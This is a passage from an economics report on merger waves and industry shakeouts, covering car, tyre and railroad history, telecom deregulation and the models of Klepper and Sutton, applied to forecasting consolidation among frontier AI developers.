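| Situation | Shocks and credit | Misvaluation | Defensive buying and scarce targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices are high but loans are expensive | Few deals | Many deals, paid in shares | Deals wherever rivals want the same targets |
| Share prices crash | Fewer deals, except to remove excess capacity | Share deals stop; cash buyers look for underpriced companies | No clear change |
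| Managers expect a shock that has not happened yet | Deals wait for the shock | No change unless share prices rise | Deals happen early, and many lose money |

The q-theory adds a fourth signal, a widening gap between the most and least highly valued developers. If OpenAI's valuation fell sharply while Alphabet's held up, a merger would become more likely under this theory, even if loan rates and the average share price did not change.

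The disagreement over expected shocks matters most for a forecast. If developers come to believe that competition authorities will soon relax merger review, or that new safety rules will favour large companies, a forecaster who starts counting acquisitions when the rules change would miss any made in anticipation. Counting should start when developers first show that they expect the change, for example in their filings.

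Toxvaerd's model also allows a range of outcomes when everyone knows the conditions, so the same conditions can produce an early wave or a late one. Rivals' actions are therefore evidence in themselves. If two of the five leading developers agreed to merge, a forecaster who takes pre-emption seriously should immediately raise the probability of a second merger, without waiting for credit or share prices to move.

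## Rising fixed costs and shakeouts

The United States had 271 car makers in 1909 and 286 makers of personal computers in 1987, according to The Open University's *Live fast, die young*. Both industries had grown from almost nothing to those peaks in 10 to 15 years. In both, the number of firms then fell steeply while sales kept growing, a pattern economists call a shakeout.

The car industry eventually lost 97% of its firms, which would leave about eight, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Ken Simons*, a profile of an economist who studies shakeouts. Some firms merged, as when General Motors bought Oldsmobile and Cadillac. But far more closed or turned to other products, so counting only mergers would miss most of the consolidation.

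Explanations of shakeouts usually start with fixed costs, such as research, which stay the same however much a firm sells. A firm with more sales can spread these costs over more units.

### Klepper's model

*Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (Klepper, 1996) shows that an industry can go through a shakeout without any outside shock.

1. A new product attracts many firms. They start small, because expanding quickly is expensive.
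2. Each firm can spend money on research that lowers its production costs. The saving applies to every unit it makes, so research pays more for a larger firm, and larger firms do more of it.
3. As firms expand, total output rises and the price falls.
4. Newcomers still have to start small and with high costs. Eventually the price is too low for even the most capable newcomer to make a profit, and entry stops.
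5. The price keeps falling. The smallest and least inventive firms leave, and the survivors take over their customers, which makes research pay even better for them.

If a firm makes Q units and spends r on research that lowers the cost of each unit by l(r), the research adds Q × l(r) − r to its profit. If l(r) is 0.002 × √r dollars, a firm making 1 million units maximizes its profit by spending $1 million, which saves $2 a unit at a research cost of $1 a unit. A firm making 10 million units maximizes its profit by spending $100 million, which saves $20 a unit at a research cost of $10 a unit. The larger firm's net gain from research is $9 a unit higher, even though both firms have equally good researchers.

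Klepper's argument depends on firms using their improvements only in their own products. If a firm could easily sell its improvements to rivals, or if rivals could copy them, size would matter much less.

### One innovation that raises the efficient size

*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) attributes shakeouts to a single large innovation. Firms that adopt it can produce far more at a lower cost, and firms that fail to adopt it have to leave the industry.

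Suppose customers buy 100 million tyres a year and tyres are cheapest to make in firms that produce 1 million each. The industry has room for 100 firms. A new machine then raises the most efficient output to 5 million per firm, and the lower price raises sales to 150 million. Now there is room for only 30 firms. If sales had risen to 500 million, all 100 could have stayed, so a shakeout happens only when the efficient size grows faster than the market.

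Jovanovic and MacDonald fitted their model to American tyre makers, many of which closed during the 1920s. The data suggested that the cause was the Banbury mixer, a 1916 machine for mixing rubber. Car sales did not seem to explain the closures. The industry had other major inventions, but none seems to have raised the efficient firm size enough to cause another shakeout.

A forecaster using Klepper's model would take it as a warning sign when new firms stop entering the market, while one using Jovanovic and MacDonald's model would watch for a new method that only some firms manage to adopt.

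### Evidence from four industries

Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared the theories using four American industries. The table gives approximate figures, with the implied average annual fall in the last column.

| Product | Peak number of producers | Producers left | Years from the peak | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 271 in 1909 | About 8 by the mid-1950s | 45 | 7–8% |
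| Tyres | 274 in 1922 | About 20 by 1970 | 50 | 5% |
| Televisions | About 90 in 1951 | A handful by the late 1980s | 35–40 | 8% |
| Penicillin | About 30 in 1952 | Fewer than 10 by the early 1990s | 40 | 3% |

Estimates of the peak number of firms vary, and another estimate for tyres gives 178 in 1920. The number of firms also fell faster at first than the averages suggest, with tyres losing roughly four-fifths of their producers by the mid-1930s.

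Simons's work with Klepper suggests that firms usually left at a roughly constant rate before and during a shakeout, and that the total fell because fewer new firms replaced them. Suppose that 27 firms enter an industry every year and 10% of the existing firms leave. The number settles at 270, because 10% of 270 is 27. If entry then stops and nothing else changes, half of the firms are gone in less than seven years, without any dramatic event at the start of the decline.

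Tyres may be an exception. The exit rate of tyre makers rose markedly during the shakeout, which better fits the idea that a single innovation caused it. Possible causes include the Banbury mixer and the cord tyre, a longer-lasting design that first appealed to truck owners and later replaced older kinds.

Some economists argue instead that a shakeout starts when customers settle on a standard design, because firms then have to compete on production costs. Simons rejects this because production improvements mattered long before the supposed standards appeared, and because it is easy to find some standard that emerged around the time a shakeout began.

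Klepper's model does not fit every detail. Improvements in production methods became more frequent for many years in cars and tyres, but in televisions and penicillin they were most common at the beginning, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Technological extinctions of industrial firms*. Klepper and Simons concluded that larger firms did gain more from research, but that this was true of research on products as well as production.

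A firm's history mattered too. Klepper (2002), in *Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly*, examined how the date of entry and earlier experience affected survival in the same four industries. In televisions, firms that had never made radios disappeared first, the smaller radio makers went later, and the big radio makers lasted longest. Among car makers, early entrants had a strong advantage. By 1930, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had more than 80% of the market, according to Klepper, in *What Do We Know about Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries?*

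### How common are shakeouts?

Klepper and Simons chose these four industries because their shakeouts were extreme, so they are a poor source of base rates. According to Simons's profile, most product industries lose firms after an initial rise, and falls of 30–80% are common. *Industry Shakeouts after an Innovation Breakthrough* (2024), a US Census Bureau working paper, examined the whole economy and found that shakeouts are "the exception, not the rule". It identified breakthroughs from unusually long runs of high net entry, instead of starting from famous cases.

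These findings can be reconciled. The working paper suggests that recent breakthroughs have mostly occurred in industries where size brings little advantage and firms learn what they need quickly. In the car and tyre industries, size brought a large advantage and learning was slow. The appropriate base rate for AI therefore depends on how much a developer gains from being large.

Klepper regarded lasers as an exception that supports his theory. Different uses need different lasers, so a firm that led in one kind had little advantage in another. *Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure* (Klepper and Thompson, 2003) models firms that grow when new submarkets appear and shrink when their own disappear, and compares the model with data on lasers. The number of laser makers eventually fell by about half within ten years, after a new type of laser replaced several others.

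Like the early laser makers, AI developers that specialise in law, medicine or computer code can survive beside much larger rivals as long as customers need a separate model for each job. If a general model does most of these jobs well enough, the submarkets merge and the specialists lose their protection.

### Why a larger market may not have more firms

John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that whether a growing market supports more companies depends on the kind of fixed cost they face.

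Suppose that every firm must pay the same amount, F, to enter a market where customers spend S in total. In a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce, each of N equal firms earns S/N² before paying F. Firms keep entering until S/N² = F, so:

N = √(S/F)

If the market becomes four times as large, the number of firms doubles.

Now suppose that firms can choose how much to spend on quality, and that customers prefer the better product. A larger market increases the reward for having the best product, so every firm spends more, and the extra spending uses up the extra revenue. If improving quality by 1% raises its cost by β%, the number of firms is the largest whole number N for which:

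(N − 1)²/N ≤ β/2

Market size does not appear in this formula. The table compares the two cases, with an entry cost of $1 billion in the first and β = 8 in the second.

| Customers' total spending | Firms when the entry cost is fixed | Firms when quality wins customers | Each firm's spending on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 | 5 | $3.2 billion |
| $400 billion | 20 | 5 | $12.8 billion |
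| $1,600 billion | 40 | 5 | $51.2 billion |

The number of firms depends on β, which measures how steeply costs rise with quality. The market has room for only two firms if β is 2 but nine if it is 16, because when better quality is very expensive, no firm can pull far ahead by outspending the others. Sutton's general result is a lower limit on concentration, so it rules out a market of many tiny firms but does not predict how many will survive. It also assumes that spending on quality wins customers throughout the market, which was not true of lasers.

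### The case for a few developers or only one

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly. When they wrote, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) identify pre-training, the long computation that produces a general model, as the largest fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, adds a smaller fixed cost for each use. Answering a customer's question costs relatively little. One general model can serve many industries, so a developer can spread the cost of pre-training over all of them.

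The saving from having one developer instead of two depends on the cost of training relative to the cost of answering questions. If training costs $10 billion and answering customers' questions costs $20 billion, a single developer spends $30 billion. Two developers that each train a model spend $40 billion between them, a third more. If answering the questions costs $200 billion, the second developer adds less than 5%. Market growth would therefore weaken the case for a natural monopoly if training costs stayed the same.

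Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on computing to train leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. They put the cost of computing for Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million in 2023. If that cost tripled every year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2031. Such a trend can hardly continue for long, but if Sutton is right, developers will raise their spending as their market grows, and the larger market will not have room for many more of them.

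Fierce competition can lead to a shakeout. Korinek and Vipra reported that in late 2024 the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of answering questions. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling nearly identical products undercut one another until the price equals the running cost. At that price, developers can't recover the cost of training, so such competition can last only while investors, a profitable parent company or a government covers the losses.

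Experience with one model can also make customers reluctant to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a company that builds an application on a developer's model and gets better at adapting that model as people use it. When this effect is strong enough, the developer charges a low price at first so that the application company gains experience and stays. The result is theoretical and does not rely on measured switching costs. It weakens if the company can reuse its experience with another developer's model.

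The strongest evidence for this side is how unequal developers' revenues have become. Cohere's 2025 revenue was $240 million, while Anthropic now earns about $17 billion a quarter. In Klepper's model, that gap makes almost any improvement worth far more to Anthropic than to Cohere, even if Cohere's researchers are just as good.

### The case that models will become a commodity

A commodity is a product, such as electricity, that customers buy on price because every supplier's version is much the same. If AI models become commodities, a leading developer can't charge enough extra to cover the cost of its lead.

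By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Just over a year earlier, when Korinek and Vipra first described OpenAI's dominance, GPT-4 had seemed to justify fears of monopoly.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that the crowding continued. They studied 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The gaps could have shrunk simply because the leading developers released several versions each, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. With a 100-point gap,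 voters prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time.

For every 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category such as mathematics or coding, its next release also gained about 4.8 points more in that category. Raman and colleagues explain the crowding partly by diminishing returns, since a leader gets less from each extra dollar than a follower does. In Sutton's model, this corresponds to a high β, which leaves room for more firms.

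Followers can also copy leaders through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and so gets part of the benefit of the leader's research without paying for it. Open-weight models allow even more copying, since other developers can build on them directly. Xu and colleagues cite more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Both practices undermine Klepper's assumption that a firm's improvements stay inside the firm.

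Some customers can easily switch between AI developers. On the routing service OpenRouter, whose users switch more readily than most, the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same market concentration rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Raman and colleagues.

Grogan (2026) makes the commodity argument in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, concluding that large-scale pre-training no longer protects a developer from competition. Grogan notes that DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million to train a model that matched OpenAI's o1, whereas the head of Anthropic had predicted that leading models would cost $5–10 billion in 2025–2026. OpenAI also pre-trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, and improved GPT-5 mostly through later training.

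The DeepSeek comparison is weaker than it looks because the reported cost covers only computing for the underlying model's final training run, leaving out earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases. Grogan also thought that developers' valuations were about to collapse, but Anthropic's roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026.

### Weighing the two cases

Frontier AI is crowded, but that does not show it will escape a shakeout. The car industry was at its most crowded in 1909 and the tyre industry in 1922, before their shakeouts. Leaderboards may also understate the leaders' advantage, because people comparing two short answers can't tell which model would do better on a task that takes several days.

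xAI's history supports both sides. It showed that a newcomer with enough money could catch up quickly. But within three years of its founding it had merged into a richer company.

Open-weight models sustain competition only while somebody pays to train them. Meta released its Llama models openly through 2025, but in 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues note. OpenAI, by contrast, added some open-weight models while keeping its best ones closed. If several of the large Chinese developers also withheld the weights of their new models, much of the downward pressure on prices would disappear.

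Even if models become a commodity, few companies may make them. Ordinary memory chips are close to a commodity, but the industry has shrunk to a few large producers, and three firms supply essentially all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to Akimitsu. Firms with high fixed costs and no other income struggle at commodity prices. Electricity is a misleading comparison in this respect, because many companies generate it but usually only one owns the local wires.

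Anthropic's accounts suggest that the best models are not yet a commodity. In the second quarter of 2026, its computing costs were just under half of its revenue, and those costs covered more than answering customers' questions. Customers are evidently paying well above the cost of running the models.

The most plausible outcome is several large developers, probably with different strengths, and far fewer smaller ones training general models. A monopoly would require one developer to improve much faster than its rivals could copy it. For dozens of healthy developers to survive, training costs would have to stop rising, or governments and parent companies would have to keep covering them.

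### Losing half the developers without a merger

Thirteen companies are now at the frontier or close behind it. Even if no new ones join them and none of them merge, the number falls as developers fail or stop training their own models. The table shows how long the number would take to halve at different exit rates, and where it would settle if one new developer arrived every two years.

| Share of developers that leave each year | Years until half are gone, with no entry | Number that remain in the long run, with one entrant every two years |
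|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 10 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 5 |
| 16% | 4.0 | 3 |

The 16% rate is implied by the ten best-funded generative AI start-ups of early 2024, and the lower rates are closer to those of the four historical industries. All these rates are probably too high for Google, Anthropic and the smaller developers that have government support.

None of the thirteen companies was founded after 2023, which may mean that entry to the leading group has already stopped, although well-funded newcomers such as Discovery Loop could still join it. Shakeouts have tended to come sooner in industries whose prices fell quickly, and OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months after GPT-4's release.

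A developer's exit may also be hard to notice, because a company can keep its name, staff and customers while replacing its own model with a rival's or an open-weight one. Forecasters should keep a dated list of companies that have trained a new general model themselves in the past twelve months, and record whether each departure was a merger, a failure or a change of business.

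## How American railroads consolidated

A failed railroad usually kept running, because its customers still needed it and its track had no other use, whereas a failed car maker's factory usually closed or turned to other work. Railroads therefore consolidated mostly through changes of ownership, not through bankrupt competitors shutting down.

### Overbuilding and rate wars

Railroads took 15–20% of all American investment in the 1870s and 1880s, according to Whitten's *The Depression of 1893*. Construction averaged about 8,000 miles a year between 1879 and 1883 and reached a record 12,984 miles in 1887. Much of the money was borrowed, and a good deal came from abroad, chiefly Britain. By 1892 only 44% of railroad shares paid a dividend.

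Several railroads often connected the same cities. Daggett's *Railroad Reorganization* (1908) describes five independent companies fighting for traffic between Chicago and the Atlantic coast after the Baltimore & Ohio reached Chicago in 1874. A railroad official later testified that the Baltimore & Ohio's president had boasted he could, like Samson, pull down the temple of rates on his rivals' heads. The fight affected the price of carrying grain from Chicago to New York.

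| Date | Cents per 100 pounds | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 1873 | 60 | The Baltimore & Ohio had not yet arrived |
| March 1875 | 30 | First rate war |
| Early March 1876 | 45 | General agreement of December 1875 |
| May 1876 | 20 | The agreement had collapsed |
| June 1881 | 15 | New rate war, after agreements in 1877, 1878 and 1879 |
| October 1881 | 12.5 | The war continued |

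Albert Fink, who managed the railroads' price agreements, testified in 1879 that 15 cents barely covered the cost of carrying grain. Railroads still charged less because most of their costs stayed the same whether or not the trains ran.

Suppose two railroads each carry 10 million tons a year at $2 a ton. Moving a ton costs $0.80, and interest and upkeep cost each company $10 million a year, so each makes a yearly profit of $2 million. A slump then cuts traffic by a fifth, and each loses $0.4 million. If one lowers its price to $1.80 and takes 3 million tons from the other, it makes $1 million and its rival loses $4 million. The rival then matches the price and wins back its traffic, and each loses $2 million. A merged company could charge $2.20 and make $2.4 million if it lost no customers.

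Railroads made price agreements to avoid undercutting one another, but a company that kept its promise could lose its traffic to one that did not. The Baltimore & Ohio complained in 1879 that low rates on the northern lines had practically driven it out of the market, and that it was hauling empty cars home from Chicago. In 1887 Congress banned pools, in which railroads shared out traffic or revenue. Ten years later the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, also covered agreements on rates. After that, owning a rival was the surest way to stop it from cutting prices.

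### The panic of 1893

The financial panic of 1893 hurt railroads' traffic and funding at the same time. By Whitten's figures, new securities issued in Britain fell from £142.6 million in 1890 to £49.1 million in 1893, so railroads could no longer count on foreign investors to cover a shortfall.

In a receivership, a court appoints a manager to run a company that cannot pay its debts. Daggett counts more than 27,000 miles of railroad that entered receivership in 1893, about 15% of the network. Bradstreet's *Some Results of the Business Year 1893* gives a higher share, 24% of the mileage and 20% of the bonded debt, probably because it includes railroads that had failed earlier. Foreclosure sales covered 40,503 miles between 1894 and 1898.

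The New York banker J. P. Morgan took a leading part in reorganising several of the largest failures. Daggett explains the terms for the Northern Pacific, which ran from the Great Lakes region to the Pacific coast:

1. The plan combined 54 separate corporations into one.
2. Creditors exchanged their old bonds for a mixture of new bonds, which paid less interest, and shares. Holders of one class of bonds saw their guaranteed income fall from 5% to 2%.
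3. Shareholders had to pay in $15 for each common share, although the shares were trading at $3.50. They agreed because they expected the price to recover.
4. Fixed charges fell from $10.5 million a year to $6.1 million, even though the total of bonds and shares rose from $272 million to $311 million.
5. Five trustees, including Morgan and a representative of Deutsche Bank, controlled the shareholders' votes. They gave the votes back in 1901.

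The company's net earnings in 1895 were slightly below the reduced charges, so the plan depended on earnings recovering. Gross earnings nearly tripled between 1898 and 1907. The reorganisation also changed who controlled the company. Daggett thinks that Morgan and James J. Hill probably controlled the Northern Pacific from then on. Hill already ran the Great Northern, which competed with it along much of the same route.

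### Mergers came with the recovery

Few large railroads combined while the slump lasted. The economy started to recover in mid-1897, and most of the reorganisations were complete by 1899. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, reported that more than 25,000 miles of line came under the control of other railroads between July 1899 and November 1900. That was over an eighth of the network.

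By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of American track. Their leaders were Hill, Morgan, the financier E. H. Harriman, the Vanderbilt and Gould families, the Pennsylvania Railroad and the Moore brothers of the Rock Island. If the seven had been equal in size, the national HHI would have been only about 650, far below today's threshold for a highly concentrated market. But a national HHI does not reflect the lack of choice facing a farmer who could reach only one station by wagon.

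The Rock Island had paid dividends throughout the 1890s, so it did not combine out of distress. The Moores, who were company promoters, bought control in 1901. In 1902 they exchanged each share, which had been trading at $172.50, for a bundle of securities that was worth $194.80 six months later. The governor of Iowa complained that the exchange had not added a mile of track. The exchange did make control much cheaper. The new preferred shares elected most of the directors, so about $22.5 million of them was enough to control a system with $320 million of stock and bonds.

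In 1903 the Rock Island bought another large railroad, the St. Louis & San Francisco, with its own new shares and bonds. Daggett reports that good judges considered the price too high. The purchase fits the explanation that companies buy others with overpriced shares better than the explanation that they merge in response to rate wars. The Rock Island system grew from 3,819 miles in 1901 to 14,270 in 1907, when operating costs, taxes and fixed charges took 87% of its income.

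Easy finance had run out by July 1903, when the Rock Island proposed a $250 million bond issue and found no takers in New York. It sold $25 million of bonds in November 1904. Harford's two conditions for a merger wave, a shock and easy finance, describe this period fairly well. The shock came in 1893, easy finance returned in about 1897, and mergers slowed when it disappeared again.

### Manufacturers did the same

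The railroads' mergers coincided with the industrial merger wave of 1895–1904, in which more than 1,800 manufacturing firms disappeared into consolidations. The best-known account of the wave is Naomi Lamoreaux's *The Great Merger Movement in American Business* (1985). Of the 93 consolidations whose market shares Lamoreaux could trace, 72 had at least 40% of their industry and 42 had at least 70%.

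Her explanation resembles what happened to the railroads. Manufacturers of steel, paper and other mass-produced goods had built large, expensive plants shortly before the Panic of 1893. When demand fell, they cut prices to keep the plants busy, tried to agree on prices, and merged once the agreements failed. Price wars were worst where the firms were closely matched and had expanded quickly just before the panic. Industries whose firms sold distinct, established brands mostly avoided price wars.

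Many of the new companies soon lost much of their market share, because the higher prices attracted new competitors. Lamoreaux concluded that such mergers lasted only if something kept newcomers out.

Unlike Lamoreaux, the economist Ralph Nelson emphasised the stock market. Promoters could earn large fees by merging companies and selling the shares to an eager public. The timing supports his explanation, because his 1959 count shows more than 1,200 firms disappearing in 1899, against about 300 the year before, and that peak came during a boom, six years after the panic. Lamoreaux's account better explains why some industries combined and others did not. Both could be right if the slump gave firms a reason to merge and the boom supplied the money.

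### Northern Securities and the plan of 1920

In 1901 the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific bought the Burlington, which linked both to Chicago. Harriman wanted a share of the Burlington. When Hill and Morgan refused, he tried to buy control of the Northern Pacific on the stock market. The two sides settled by putting the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific under a new holding company, Northern Securities.

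The federal government sued Northern Securities, and in March 1904 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that it was illegal. The company ran no trains, but by owning two parallel railroads it ended the competition between them. In 1912 the Court ordered the Union Pacific to give up its controlling stake in the Southern Pacific, which Harriman had bought in 1901.

The Northern Securities ruling did more to discourage new mergers between parallel lines than to revive competition between the two railroads in the case. Hill and his allies still owned large stakes in both, and the two railroads kept the Burlington. They merged in 1970, 66 years after the ruling. Martynova and Renneboog report that the economist George Stigler suggested stricter enforcement after Northern Securities and a lack of capital help explain why the early manufacturing monopolies did not regain dominance through mergers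 in the 1920s.

By 1920 Congress wanted more mergers. The federal government had run the railroads during the First World War, and many smaller lines looked too weak to survive alone. The Transportation Act of 1920 required the Interstate Commerce Commission to draw up a plan for combining the railroads into a limited number of systems that would still compete. William Ripley, the Harvard economist who had encouraged Daggett's research, did the preparatory work. The Commission published a draft with 19 systems in 1921 and a final plan with 21 in December 1929, a few weeks after the stock-market crash.

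Nobody carried out the plan because the Commission had no power to force a merger, strong railroads did not want the debts of weak ones, and they disagreed about who should get the attractive lines. Congress dropped the requirement in 1940.

Financial distress did not lead to a railroad merger wave in the 1930s, even though by the end of the decade bankrupt companies owned nearly a third of American track, a larger share than in the 1890s. Finance stayed scarce for years, reorganisations dragged on in court, and every combination needed the Commission's approval.

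The next wave began in the late 1950s, when trucks were taking much of the railroads' freight. Its largest merger joined the Pennsylvania and the New York Central, which had competed in the rate wars, as Penn Central in February 1968. The company was bankrupt by June 1970. The Union Pacific applied to buy the Rock Island in 1964, and the regulator took ten years to approve the purchase, with conditions. By then the Rock Island was so run down that the Union Pacific withdrew. The Rock Island went bankrupt in 1975 and shut down in 1980.

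### After the Staggers Act

The Staggers Act of October 1980 let railroads set most of their own rates, sign confidential contracts with customers and abandon unprofitable lines more easily. It also set deadlines for merger review. The number of Class I railroads, the regulator's category for the largest companies, fell from about 40 in 1980 to fewer than ten by 2000.

Part of that fall occurred because the regulator raised the revenue needed to count as Class I, so some railroads left the list without merging or closing. The main mergers are a better guide to consolidation.

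| Year completed | Merger |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Chessie System and Seaboard Coast Line form CSX |
| 1982 | Norfolk & Western and Southern form Norfolk Southern |
| 1982 | Union Pacific buys Missouri Pacific and Western Pacific |
| 1995 | Burlington Northern and Santa Fe form BNSF |
| 1996 | Union Pacific buys Southern Pacific |
| 1999 | CSX and Norfolk Southern divide Conrail, the successor to Penn Central |

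The mergers of 1980–82 came too soon for the Staggers Act to have caused them. CSX formed weeks after the law passed, and its founders had been negotiating since the late 1970s. At most, companies merged in anticipation of deregulation, as theories of defensive buying describe. The mergers of 1995–99 happened during that decade's economy-wide merger wave, when capital was plentiful.

The Union Pacific's purchase of the Southern Pacific led to months of severe delays in 1997 and 1998. When BNSF and Canadian National proposed to combine in December 1999, the Surface Transportation Board, which had replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission, halted all large railroad mergers for 15 months. In 2001 it adopted stricter rules under which the companies must show that a merger would enhance competition, not just preserve it. No two Class I railroads merged until 2023, when Canadian Pacific combined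 with Kansas City Southern, leaving six. The Board reviewed that merger under the older rules because it had exempted Kansas City Southern, as the smallest Class I railroad, from the new ones.

### Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern

The first full test of the 2001 rules is the Union Pacific's proposed $85 billion purchase of Norfolk Southern (Progressive Railroading, *Everybody's got opinions*, 2026). The combined railroad would have more than 50,000 miles of track in 43 states (Franz, 2026). The two networks mostly meet end to end, with the Union Pacific in the West and Norfolk Southern in the East, unlike the parallel lines in Northern Securities.

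Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern argue that their merger would bring growth. Their estimates include $1 billion a year in operating savings and 2.1 million truckloads moved from road to rail, according to Chirls (2026), *Union Pacific, Norfolk Southern defend rail merger application as STB review advances*. Opponents include shippers' associations, two unions and the rival railroads BNSF and CPKC. Canadian National argues that the application meets neither the 2001 rules nor the earlier ones, according to RTTNews' *Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern seek STB approval for merger*.

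| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | The companies give notice that they will apply |
| 19 December 2025 | They file the application |
| 16 January 2026 | The Board unanimously rejects it as incomplete |
| 28 May 2026 | The Board accepts a revised version but pauses the review to get more information |
| 18 August 2026 | The review resumes |
| September 2026 | The Board unanimously refuses to dismiss the application |
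| 16 February 2027 | Responses to comments are due |
| 28 May 2027 | Final briefs are due |

The Surface Transportation Board (2026) stressed that the January rejection was only about missing information. In its August notice, *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger* (2026), the Board also took no position on the merits. The merger was still under review in December 2026. Rocker (2026) told Union Pacific's customers in *Timeline Set for UP-NS Merger Decision* that the Board must decide within 90 days of closing the record. Franz expects a ruling in late summer 2027 at the earliest, and later if the environmental review is unfinished. Union Pacific (2026) expects to complete the deal in the second half of 2027.

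Even on that schedule, the merger will have taken about two years from notice to completion. Two years is probably near the upper end for a merger of AI developers, because railroads have their own regulator and an unusually formal procedure. A merger that took that long could still miss a forecasting question's 2028 deadline.

### How long the mergers took to come

| Shock | Year | Peak of mergers | Lag |
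|---|---|---|---|
| Panic, railroads | 1893 | 1899–1901 | 6–8 years |
| Panic, manufacturers | 1893 | 1899 | 6 years |
| Court ruling against rate agreements | 1897 | 1899–1901 | 2–4 years |
| Order to draw up a merger plan | 1920 | None | No wave followed |
| Great Depression | 1929 | 1960s | Over 30 years, mostly for other reasons |
| Staggers Act | 1980 | 1995–99 | 15–19 years |

The estimated lag depends heavily on which event counts as the shock. Measuring from the peak of construction in 1887 gives a lag of 12–14 years for the first wave. The railroads' main response to the Staggers Act also came outside the range of one to six years in Soegiharto's list of deregulated industries.

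The return of financing is a more consistent predictor of merger waves. Railroad mergers peaked two to four years after the recovery of 1897, and no wave came in the 1930s, when financing did not fully recover. However, this pattern comes from very few cases, and the mergers of 1980–82 do not fit it, since American interest rates were then close to record highs.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers, like railroads, pay heavily before they can sell anything. Grogan collects estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000 and training GPT-4.5 in 2025 cost about $500 million. Developers' contracts for reserved computing are even more like the railroads' fixed charges, because answering one more question costs a developer almost nothing until its reserved chips are all in use. If demand fell short, a developer would have the same reason to cut prices as a railroad with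 empty cars.

Lamoreaux's conditions for a price war fit the leading AI developers well, since they are closely matched and expanding quickly with expensive equipment. The only missing condition is a slump in demand, which has not happened so far.

Both industries also relied on outside money, though from different kinds of investor. The British investors who bought railroad securities wanted interest and dividends, while Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, also sell it computing. Grogan argues that an ordinary investor would press a company to keep its computing bill down, but an investor that supplies the computing benefits from a larger one. The Union Pacific had a cruder version of this problem in the 1860s, when insiders owned Crédit Mobilier, the construction company that overcharged it for building the line. Investors that also supply computing may therefore keep a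 developer going longer than its finances justify, and may be slower to notice overbuilding.

The reorganisations of the 1890s suggest that control of a company could change through bankruptcy even if its founders can veto a takeover, because the creditors would have a large say in who owned it afterwards. Anthropic is far from bankruptcy, but if it could not pay for the computing it has reserved, Google and Amazon might accept shares in place of some of the money, as the Northern Pacific's bondholders did.

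The railroads' timing is much less likely to carry over to AI. Track lasts for decades, so the Northern Pacific could spend three years in receivership and come out with an asset that grew more valuable as people settled the region. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, and a model can fall behind its rivals in months. A developer that stopped training for three years would have little left that anyone wanted to buy. If financial distress leads to mergers in AI, they will probably happen within a year or so, while the researchers are still there, and the buyers will be companies that don't need to wait for lending to recover.

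Track also serves only one route, so anyone who wanted the traffic between two towns had to buy the railroad that joined them or build another beside it. Chips in a data centre can run any company's models, so when an AI developer fails, its suppliers can rent them to a competitor the following week. Excess capacity in AI would also shrink as old chips wore out and nobody replaced them, whereas surplus track kept railroads in rate wars for a generation.

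## How telecoms and internet companies consolidated after 1996

Investment in telephone companies and internet start-ups boomed in the late 1990s, and investors lost confidence in both in 2000. By the end of 2006, two companies had absorbed most of the large American telephone carriers. About half of the internet start-ups closed, and few merged.

### The Telecommunications Act

Until 1984, AT&T owned most of the American telephone system. It then gave up its local business to settle a government lawsuit, and 22 local telephone companies became seven regional ones of roughly equal size, according to Verizon's *Corporate History*. Each of these "Baby Bells" had nearly all the local customers in its region, but the settlement barred it from selling them long-distance calls. AT&T kept its long-distance business, in which it competed with MCI and Sprint.

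President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on 8 February 1996. It required the Bells to connect rivals to their networks and to rent them parts of those networks. A Bell that had opened its local market this way could start selling long-distance calls. Jamison (2026), in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, explains that lawmakers expected the Bells and the long-distance companies to enter each other's markets, but the plan did not work as intended. Long distance was a separate business only because of regulation, and the two kinds of company combined after the barrier fell.

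Jamison blames the detailed network-sharing rules for years of litigation. Reed Hundt, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) when the Act passed, considers the rules necessary. But in a chapter of the same volume that compares the 1990s with AI, he argues that policymakers failed to anticipate the boom and bust.

### Mergers between neighbours

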